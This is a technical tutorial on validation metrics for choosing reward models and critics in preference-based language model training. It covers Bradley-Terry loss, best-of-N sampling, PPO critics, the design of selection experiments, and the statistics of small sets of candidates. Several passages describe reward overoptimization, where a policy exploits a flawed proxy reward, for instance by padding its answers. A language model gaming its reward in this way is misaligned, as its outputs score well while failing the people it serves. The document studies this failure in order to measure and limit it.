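# Validation metrics for selecting reward models and critics in preference-based language model training

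## What is being selected: reward models, critics and the outputs they shape

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers fit it to records of which answers people preferred, then train the language model to score well. Suppose a team has eight trained reward models but can do only one full training run. The reward models differ in their pretrained model, mix of preference data, learning rate and random seed, as is common. All eight look sensible on the few prompts the team tries. The team must choose one for the run, and it won't learn what the other seven would have produced.

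Trying all eight is rarely feasible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, reports that reinforcement learning for a single 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Eight such runs would have taken roughly 2,560 GPU-days, plus the cost of paying people to judge the results.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this comparison in practice with nine well-regarded public reward models, and stopped at nine because of the cost. They used each one to train a copy of the same language model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on the same 8,000 prompts, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the best of the nine trained models was rated 1216 and the worst 1172. The starting model was rated 1178, above four of them. The margins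 of error are around ten points, so it is safer to say that those four training runs gained nothing than that they did harm. Larger reward models did not reliably give better results. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model produced one rated 31 points higher than its 20-billion-parameter sibling did.

Training doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and code, because developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a separate branch of training. Developers use preferences for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or how good a summary is.

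### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which one the judge preferred. Labelers often produce many pairs at a time. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two labelers agreed only about 73 percent of the time, so a model of preferences has to predict the probability that one response is preferred over the other.

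The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent.

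To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, which they read off at the last token of the response. They then adjust the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, that means minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

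A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.31, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction adds 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

Only the gap appears in these formulas. Add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, subtract 2 from every response to another, and each predicted probability stays exactly where it was. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. They prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and also the same best policy under the usual training objective. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model that writes the responses.)

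For the team with eight candidates, this means that a difference in average score between two reward models, such as 4 versus 1, is not meaningful. Even within one model, a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first response is better. Developers often shift a model's scores to a common zero, as they did for InstructGPT by making the human-written demonstrations average 0, but a single shift doesn't remove the offsets between prompts. The loss does determine the spread of the scores, because doubling every gap changes the predicted probabilities.

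### Two ways to use a reward model

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. The policy's weights do not change. The output depends only on which response scores highest, so two reward models that rank the responses identically give identical outputs.

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy's weights to make a response more probable if it scored above a baseline and less probable if it scored below. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the common algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a signal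 of +2 and the rest get about −0.67 each. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In both, a constant added to every score for the same prompt cancels out. PPO, the oldest of the three, trains a separate critic to supply a baseline at every token.

Left alone, a policy under this kind of training can drift a long way from where it began. The usual measure of the drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

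$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ measures how far training has moved the policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$. It is the average log ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$, taken over responses sampled from $\pi$. A divergence of zero means the policy has not moved, and a divergence of 6 nats means that a typical response has become about 400 times more probable. Training normally maximizes expected reward minus a penalty on this divergence, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The OpenAI summarization team used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward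 model was trained on.

The second reason carries more weight than it may seem to. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reward model overrates a kind of response by one point, training can make it common even if the initial policy almost never produced it.

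Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of outputs, but less. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves this upper bound, which many papers quote as the exact value. For example, if a policy always writes the same response, picking the best of sixteen copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0.

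*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a main experiment in which a large reward model stood in for the truth and smaller ones were trained on its labels. When outputs were optimized against a small model, the large model's score, called the gold reward, rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization, and it means that a candidate's own score after training is no evidence that the outputs are good. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable gain, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

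### Writing as a sequence of steps

Reward models judge finished answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Critics belong to this second picture, which treats writing as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action is the next token. Taking an action simply appends the token to the text, so there is no randomness in the world, only in the policy's choice. The reward arrives at the end, when the policy emits the token that closes the response and the reward model scores the whole. (Many PPO implementations also charge the KL penalty token by token, which adds small costs along the way.)

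The value function answers the question of how much reward to expect from here:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid s \,\big]$$

where $s$ is the text so far and the policy $\pi$ writes the remainder. A critic is a model that tries to predict this number.

In a made-up example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the response will be three tokens: "It's", "Canberra", and the token that ends the text. The policy always starts with "It's", then writes "Canberra" 60 percent of the time and "Sydney" 40 percent. After "Canberra", it stops 80 percent of the time, which scores 1, and otherwise continues and makes a mistake, which scores 0.5. Any answer with "Sydney" scores 0.

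| Text so far | What can happen next | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | "It's" | 0.54 |
| "It's" | "Canberra" (60%) or "Sydney" (40%) | 0.54 |
| "It's Canberra" | stop (80%) or ramble (20%) | 0.90 |
| "It's Canberra", finished | nothing | 1.00 |

Each correct prediction is the average of the correct predictions one step later, weighted by how often the policy takes each step. The 0.90 is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, and the 0.54 is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0. Temporal-difference error, a common way to test critics, builds on this property. A good critic's prediction should stay the same at "It's", since that token adds no information, and rise sharply at "Canberra". If the policy had written "Sydney" instead, the prediction should have dropped to 0 immediately.

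If a better policy that writes "Canberra" 95 percent of the time replaces this one, the correct prediction after "It's" rises from 0.54 to 0.855, even though the reward model and the text are the same. The value of a partial text therefore depends on the policy that will finish it. Shan and colleagues found this when they used GPT-5, a far stronger model than the one under study, to estimate values for partial solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-5 did badly unless they gave it enough information about the model that would finish the solution.

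### Three kinds of candidate

Three different objects can produce a number for a piece of text, and people mix them up, partly because the networks look nearly identical.

The whole-answer reward model described so far has a training loss that uses only the output at the last token. The network also produces outputs at earlier tokens, but when an off-the-shelf reward model is used to judge half-written answers, these outputs are mostly noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), an ordinary reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the preferred response 90.3 percent of the time from its last output. Using the output halfway through each response, it was right 52.0 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models reached about 60 percent at the halfway point.

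A token-level scorer also learns from preferences, but it is trained so that its intermediate scores are meaningful. Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one pulling each intermediate output towards the final score and the other towards the output at the next token. On the same Qwen3 base, halfway accuracy rose to 74.3 percent and last-token accuracy held at 90.4 percent. When the retrained model scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, its score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

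Direct preference optimization (DPO) also yields a token-level scorer. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each token's score is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this score behaves like an advantage, which measures how much better the token is than expected at that point. Judging a whole answer requires summing these scores, whereas each of Nikulkov's outputs already estimates the final score. Token-level scorers can therefore measure different quantities, in which case their raw outputs are not directly comparable.

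During PPO training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the critic adjusts its predictions along each response to match those scores. In both of the OpenAI projects above, the critic started as a copy of the reward model, but the critic's own loss uses no human labels. It can therefore predict the reward model's scores accurately even when the reward model is bad. A token-level scorer also differs from the PPO critic in which continuations it averages over. Nikulkov's scorer learns from the responses in a fixed preference dataset, while the PPO critic learns from the current policy's responses and has to adapt as the policy changes.

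Bad reward models and bad critics also do different kinds of damage. A bad reward model trains the policy toward the wrong behavior. A bad critic mostly makes learning noisier, because PPO uses its prediction as a baseline, and Shan and colleagues argue that a baseline leaves the objective unchanged on average. This is strictly true only when the algorithm subtracts the baseline from the full final reward. PPO's usual settings also replace part of that reward with the critic's later predictions, so the critic's errors do affect what the policy learns. Choosing among critics also matters in practice, because when the same researchers trained one critic design ten times with different random seeds, the errors varied sharply at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

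In current research, "critic" can also mean a model that writes critiques in words. Here, the term excludes those models but includes models that reason in words and then output a number for the expected reward, such as the one Shan and colleagues propose.

### The selection problem

The team wants to know each candidate's output quality, meaning how good the responses are, by the standard that matters, after the candidate has been used to shape them. Frick and colleagues say the gold standard is to complete a full training run and test the result directly, but they call this "prohibitively expensive". Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a poor result doesn't show whether the reward model was bad or the training run went wrong.

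Output quality also depends on how the reward model is used, so the team must specify that use before it can say which of the eight candidates is best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that the best one for reinforcement learning depends on the training setup. Results can degrade badly when the reward model and the policy descend from different families of base model, whatever the reward model's benchmark score. The amount of optimization may matter just as much. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-N the gold reward follows the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). If one candidate had the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and another had $\alpha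 = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the first would be better up to about N = 15 and the second would be better from there on, by a wide margin at N = 1,000.

So a measurement that takes little compute has to stand in for one that takes much more. The team computes a metric for each candidate on held-out data that no candidate trained on. For a reward model, the metric might be how often it agrees with the preference labels; for a critic, it might be how consistent its predictions are from one token to the next. This takes one pass over each held-out response and no training. But the held-out responses already exist, while the responses that will determine output quality come from a policy that hasn't been trained yet. How closely the held-out responses resemble that policy's responses (the coverage of the held-out data) limits what the team can learn about the run from any such metric.

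## How to test whether a metric picks the right model

Testing a metric requires running the experiment it would replace. Researchers collect a set of candidate reward models, compute the metric for each, use every candidate downstream (in best-of-N or a full training run), and measure the quality of the outputs. They then compare how the candidates rank by the metric with how they rank by output quality. If the two rankings agree, later teams can compute the metric and skip the training runs, as long as their candidates and training setup resemble those in the test.

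Researchers have economized on the downstream runs and judgments in different ways, and each economy limits what the test can show.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues made their candidate reward models by corrupting the training labels. They assembled 112,400 preference pairs from eight public datasets, held back 7,052 for validation, and made ten versions of the rest, each with a different share of labels flipped so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. They then trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct each time. The smaller sets of flips are contained in the larger ones, so a version with 5 percent of its labels flipped and one with 15 percent disagree on 10 percent.

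A reward model judges the results instead of a human. Each of the ten reward models serves in turn as this judge, called the gold reward, while the other nine are candidates, or "proxies", which makes 90 gold-proxy pairs. The rotation saves a great deal of compute, because the researchers optimize against each reward model only once and can then score the results with any of the ten.

They optimized with best-of-N, using N = 1,280 on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs, for a total of about 35 million scored responses. They also ran PPO, a policy-gradient method, with the KL penalty set to zero.

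The outcome measure is the normalized drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J_{r^*}$ is the average gold reward of a policy's responses. The initial policy is $\pi_0$, the policy optimized against the proxy is $\pi$, and the policy optimized against the gold reward with the same settings is $\pi^*$. Suppose $\pi_0$ averages 0.2, $\pi$ averages 0.9 and $\pi^*$ averages 1.2. The ratio is then 0.7/1.0, so optimizing against the proxy achieved 70 percent of the gain from optimizing against the gold reward. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means that optimization made the outputs worse.

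A higher ratio is therefore better, even though Wen and colleagues call it "policy regret" and regret is normally a loss. When they report that accuracy is positively related to regret, they mean that more accurate reward models tended to give better policies.

The 90 pairs are also not independent. Each policy appears in 18 of them, nine times as $\pi$ and nine times as $\pi^*$, so one bad PPO run would affect a fifth of the data. The candidates differ only in the share of flipped labels, whereas a real team's candidates differ in base model, data and much else. A result from one kind of candidate may not carry over to another. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues tried other ways of making candidates, and accuracy tracked the best-of-N outcomes much less closely when the reward models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in base model.

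### Correlation, reciprocal rank and regret

There are several ways to compare the two orderings, and they can disagree badly.

Spearman correlation uses the whole list. Rank the $n$ candidates by the metric and again by outcome, and let $d_i$ be the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. (Pearson correlation, also common in this literature, uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.)

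Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the metric's top choice. It is one divided by the true rank of the candidate with the best metric score, averaged over repeated tests, such as Wen and colleagues' ten choices of gold. A value of 1 means that the top choice was always the best candidate. A value near 0.5 could mean that the top choice was always the second-best candidate, or that it was the best half the time and close to the worst otherwise.

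Selection regret measures what the mistake cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define it as

$$100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain that any candidate produced, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the candidate with the best metric score. A regret of 30 means that the team lost 30 percent of the gain it could have had. Unlike the drop ratio, it compares the choice with the best available candidate and not with the gold reward, so it can be zero when all the candidates are poor.

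In the following invented example, five candidates have been ranked by two metrics.

| Candidate | Gain in gold reward | True rank | Rank by metric 1 | Rank by metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0.45 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.30 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Metric 1 swaps only the top two candidates. Its squared rank differences sum to 2, so its correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which would look excellent in a paper. But a team using it would train with B and lose half of the available gain, a regret of 50. Metric 2 reverses the order of the last four candidates. Its squared rank differences sum to 20, so its correlation is 0, but a team using it would choose A and have a regret of 0.

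Regret is closer to what the team cares about, but it depends on only two candidates, the one the metric picked and the best one. That makes it noisy, and a regret of zero may be luck. Correlation uses all the candidates, but much of its evidence comes from ones nobody would have chosen. It makes sense to ask for both.

### What a gold reward leaves out

With a gold reward, researchers can score millions of outputs and watch overoptimization happen. The price is that the "truth" is another reward model.

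Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual reason for this size gap: human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold reward should be too complex for the proxies. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, gold and proxy have the same size and the same base model, so they may well share errors. If both overrate long answers, both will give high scores to a policy that pads its answers, and the simulation will miss a failure that human readers would notice. Gao and colleagues raise this concern about correlated reward models for their own setup too, and they point out that the simulation leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what those people want.

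The result of testing a metric can depend heavily on the gold evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that read two stories and pick one, and used them to train story-writing policies. Their gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They caution that this agreement on human-written stories doesn't establish that the evaluator is reliable on stories written by a trained policy. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall.

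Their runs also show that the outcome depends on when it is measured. One policy, trained with a judge that had been tuned for the task, peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the untuned version of the same judge had a lower peak but was at 542 at that step. The tuned judge is therefore better by peak quality but worse by final quality. A team testing a metric has to specify which of these it is using, and should check that the choice matches how it will decide when to stop training.

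### Separately trained candidates and human votes

Other researchers use separately trained reward models, like the candidates a real team would have. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 such models select the best of the same 16 responses per prompt, then scored the selected responses on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' scores on RewardBench 2, the team's own test for reward models, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the scores of the responses they selected.

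They had the resources for PPO runs with only 17 reward models, and those results were less clear. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies, unless their base model or training prompts were a poor match for the PPO run. Testing a variety of reward models is realistic, but base model, data and size all change at once, so a weak correlation is hard to explain.

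Shang and colleagues used 13 separately trained reward models to train four small language models, with three runs for each combination, or 156 runs in all. They measured the results with a gold reward from ArmoRM, a public reward model that was not among the 13. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, even for variants of accuracy that excuse errors unlikely to do harm. Repeating each run three times is good practice because a single run can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

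Human votes avoid the shared blind spots of reward models. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, however, Frick and colleagues trained with DPO on responses that the starting model had written in advance. The reward models therefore never scored output from the policies being trained, which removes much of the opportunity for overoptimization, and they acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Votes are also noisy. The two best policies were rated only 7 points apart, within the margin of error, so the experiment can't identify the best reward model, and a selection regret computed from it would partly reflect chance.

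They had also picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and any metric looks worse when the candidates are close in quality. In *R-Align* (2026), for example, the candidates' accuracies all lay between about 73 and 76 percent and had a correlation of only 0.366 with results after training. A stricter score, which also takes the judges' reasoning into account, reached 0.947. Accuracy might still separate a 60 percent model from an 80 percent one. But a team with a shortlist of good candidates is choosing within a similarly narrow range, so the low correlation may be the relevant one for that team.

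### How far chance can move the numbers

Most of these correlations come from only a few candidates. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation $\rho$ into $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ candidates. For a correlation of 0.4 from 13 candidates, $z$ is 0.42 and the standard error is 0.32. The 95 percent interval for $z$ runs from −0.20 to 1.04, or correlations from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the metric could be useless or very good. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.4 from zero would take about 25 candidates.

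Repeating training runs gives a more precise estimate of each candidate's outcome, but it doesn't add candidates. The 113 reward models in the best-of-N test give a much narrower interval, roughly 0.82 to 0.91, though even that is too narrow because some of the models are variants of one another.

Testing only a few models also makes findings of no relationship uncertain. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO runs with 17 reward models, in which accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in outcomes and accuracy on another explained more than 60 percent. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.3 (about 10 percent) has a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.7, and one of 0.77 (about 60 percent) has an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. The lack of a statistically significant result for the first benchmark is therefore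 weak evidence that it is uninformative.

Searching through many metrics adds to the problem, because the best of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. Frick and colleagues computed 12 metrics across 12 domains for their nine reward models. They report a correlation of 0.77 overall and a peak of 0.80, for accuracy weighted mostly toward each reward model's weaker categories. Even before accounting for the search, the interval around 0.80 is about 0.3 to 0.96. Correlations can also vary between experiments that use the same reward models. For PPO without a KL penalty, Wen and colleagues list a Spearman correlation of 0.61 in their main experiment and 0.48 in an appendix.

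An accuracy of $p$ measured on $m$ independent preference pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At 75 percent on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 72.3 to 77.7 percent.

Suppose a second candidate scores 77 percent, 2 points above the first. If the team tested the two on different sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence that the second is better. Testing both on the same pairs takes no extra work and cancels most of the chance variation, because a confusing or mislabeled pair tends to lower both scores. Suppose both are right or both are wrong on 920 pairs, only the second is right on 50, and only the first is right on 30. Only the 80 pairs where they differ affect the gap. The standard error falls to about $\sqrt{80}/1000$, or 0.9 points, and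 the 2-point gap is more than twice that.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. The 36 pairs from one labeler's ranking of nine responses are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the error look too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, and measure how much the difference varies across resamples.

### A test with six models

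In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which one response meets a particular user's stated criteria and the other ignores them. To validate it, they used reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO on a very small policy, and had a language model judge the outputs against the user's criteria. They report Spearman correlations of 0.2571 for best-of-N and 0.3714 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

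Those decimals reveal how many models there were. With $n = 6$, the Spearman formula reduces to $1 - \sum d_i^2/35$, so every possible value is a multiple of 1/35, and 0.2571 and 0.3714 are 9/35 and 13/35. An appendix confirms that the analysis used six models. Their published scores, averaged over the benchmark's three domains, reproduce both correlations:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Best-of-N rank | PPO rank |
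|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The squared rank differences sum to 26 for best-of-N and 22 for PPO, which gives Spearman correlations of 0.2571 and 0.3714. If all 720 orders of the six models were equally likely, the chance of a correlation at least this high would be 33 percent for best-of-N and 25 percent for PPO. With six models, a correlation must be about 0.89 to reach the conventional 5 percent threshold (two-sided).

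Selection regret looks much better, at zero in both tests, because the most accurate model, InternLM2-7B, was also the best. But this result depends on that one model. Without it, a team would have chosen Skywork-V2-8B when InternLM2-1.8B was the best available, and the regret would have been 39 percent for best-of-N and 97 percent for PPO.

Ma and colleagues defend their rankings as statistically robust because they measured each accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain, with margins of error of about 3 points. Those margins describe the uncertainty in each of the six models' accuracies, not how a seventh model would perform. InternLM2-1.8B is a useful counterexample because it scored close to chance on the benchmark but came second in both downstream tests. However, six models are too few to estimate a correlation or to show that one benchmark predicts outcomes better than another.

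## Scoring reward models by agreement with held-out preferences

Most teams start by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out of a candidate's training data for which it scores the preferred response higher. Most public benchmarks for reward models report this measure or a close variant. It requires only preference labels, not a training run, access to the policy or absolute quality ratings. The same labels can be used to compute several other measures, and which candidate is best can depend on the measure.

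### Five measures on one small table

In this invented example, people have ranked four responses to one prompt, and three reward models have scored them.

| Response | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Four responses make six pairs. Reward model X gets one pair wrong, because it puts the second-best response above the best. Reward model Y also gets one wrong, because it puts the worst response above the second-worst. Reward model Z's scores are Y's multiplied by three, so it gets the same pair wrong as Y.

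| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Picks the best of the four | no | yes | yes |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For $m$ pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, pairwise accuracy is

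$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so getting a pair wrong by 0.01 counts as much as getting it wrong by 10. This formula also counts a tied score as a full mistake. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a pairwise error that counts a tie as half a mistake. It also defends pairwise measures in general, arguing that if people only ever supply comparisons, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists for the scores to match.

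Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss averaged over held-out pairs, so it depends on the gaps between scores. Z does worse than Y because its one wrong pair is wrong by 3 points instead of 1. But Y and Z would pick the same response in any best-of-N sample, and they would train the policy identically under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. With PPO and a fixed KL penalty, tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third, which the team can undo by tripling the penalty. A fair comparison of log losses therefore requires first fitting one scaling factor per candidate on a separate slice of the held-out data, after which Y and Z would tie.

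Calibration error measures how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator groups pairs by the size of the score gap, compares the share the model got right in each group with the share the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. On Y's two pairs with a gap of 1, the formula predicts 73 percent right, but Y gets 50 percent. On its other four pairs, the formula predicts 94 percent and Y gets all of them right. The weighted average difference is 0.12. A model with random, nearly equal scores is useless but has a calibration error near zero, because the formula predicts about 50 percent right and the model gets about 50 percent right.

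Best-of-K accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top-scoring response, out of K, is the one that people ranked first. Guessing gives 1/K. It is the only measure in the table that separates X from Y, because it depends only on the top-scoring response. Picking the second-best response therefore counts the same as picking the worst. Wen and colleagues also use a softer version, which measures how far the picked response's true reward is along the range from the prompt's average to its maximum. If the true rewards above were 3, 2, 1 and 0, X would score (2 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5), or 0.33, and Y would score 1. This version needs a gold reward, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

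Within-prompt rank correlation compares the model's ordering of the responses to one prompt with the human ordering, then averages over prompts. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, τ is (5 − 1)/6. Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus one, so it adds no information to accuracy computed on all the pairs. Like accuracy, it gives a mistake at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top.

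Reward models often fail to rank the best response first. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with four candidate responses per prompt, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ordered 70 percent of pairs correctly, but even the strongest model tested found the best response only 49 percent of the time. To find the best of four responses, a model must rank it above each of the other three. If these comparisons were independent, a model with 70 percent pairwise accuracy would find the best response 34 percent of the time. The true figure is higher because the comparisons share one response, so they tend to be right or wrong together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists two video reward models with similar pairwise accuracies, 68.4 and 67.0 percent, but best-of-N accuracies of 44.8 and 36.6 percent.

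### What accuracy would imply if errors were pure noise

How good is 75 percent? There is an exact answer in the simplest case, which Wen and colleagues work through. Assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise,

$$r = r^* + z$$

where both parts follow normal distributions and the noise $z$ is independent of the true reward $r^*$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true reward over many responses to a prompt. (This $\rho$ describes a single reward model. It isn't the correlation across candidates that researchers use to test a metric.) Without noise $\rho$ is 1, and as the noise grows it falls toward 0.

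Now draw two responses at random. Let $D^*$ be the difference in their true rewards and $D$ the difference in their scores, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. These also have correlation $\rho$, so

$$D^* = U, \qquad D = \rho\, U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; W$$

with $U$ and $W$ independent standard normal variables. The model orders the pair correctly when $D$ and $D^*$ have the same sign.

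The rest is geometry. Plot $(U, W)$ as a point on a plane. Because the two variables are independent and normal with equal spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $D^*$ is positive on one side of a straight line through the origin, and $D$ is positive on one side of another such line, and the angle between the two lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which together take up $2\arccos\rho$ of the full $2\pi$. Hence

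$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Wen and colleagues give the same relationship as an integral and solve it numerically.

For normal variables, a response whose score is $c$ above average has an expected true reward $\rho^2 c$ above average. This formula applies to both best-of-N and the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because best-of-N selects responses by score alone and the ideal policy reweights them by score alone. If optimization raises the average score by 2 points and $\rho^2$ is 0.5, the average true reward rises by 1 point, and the other point is favorable noise.

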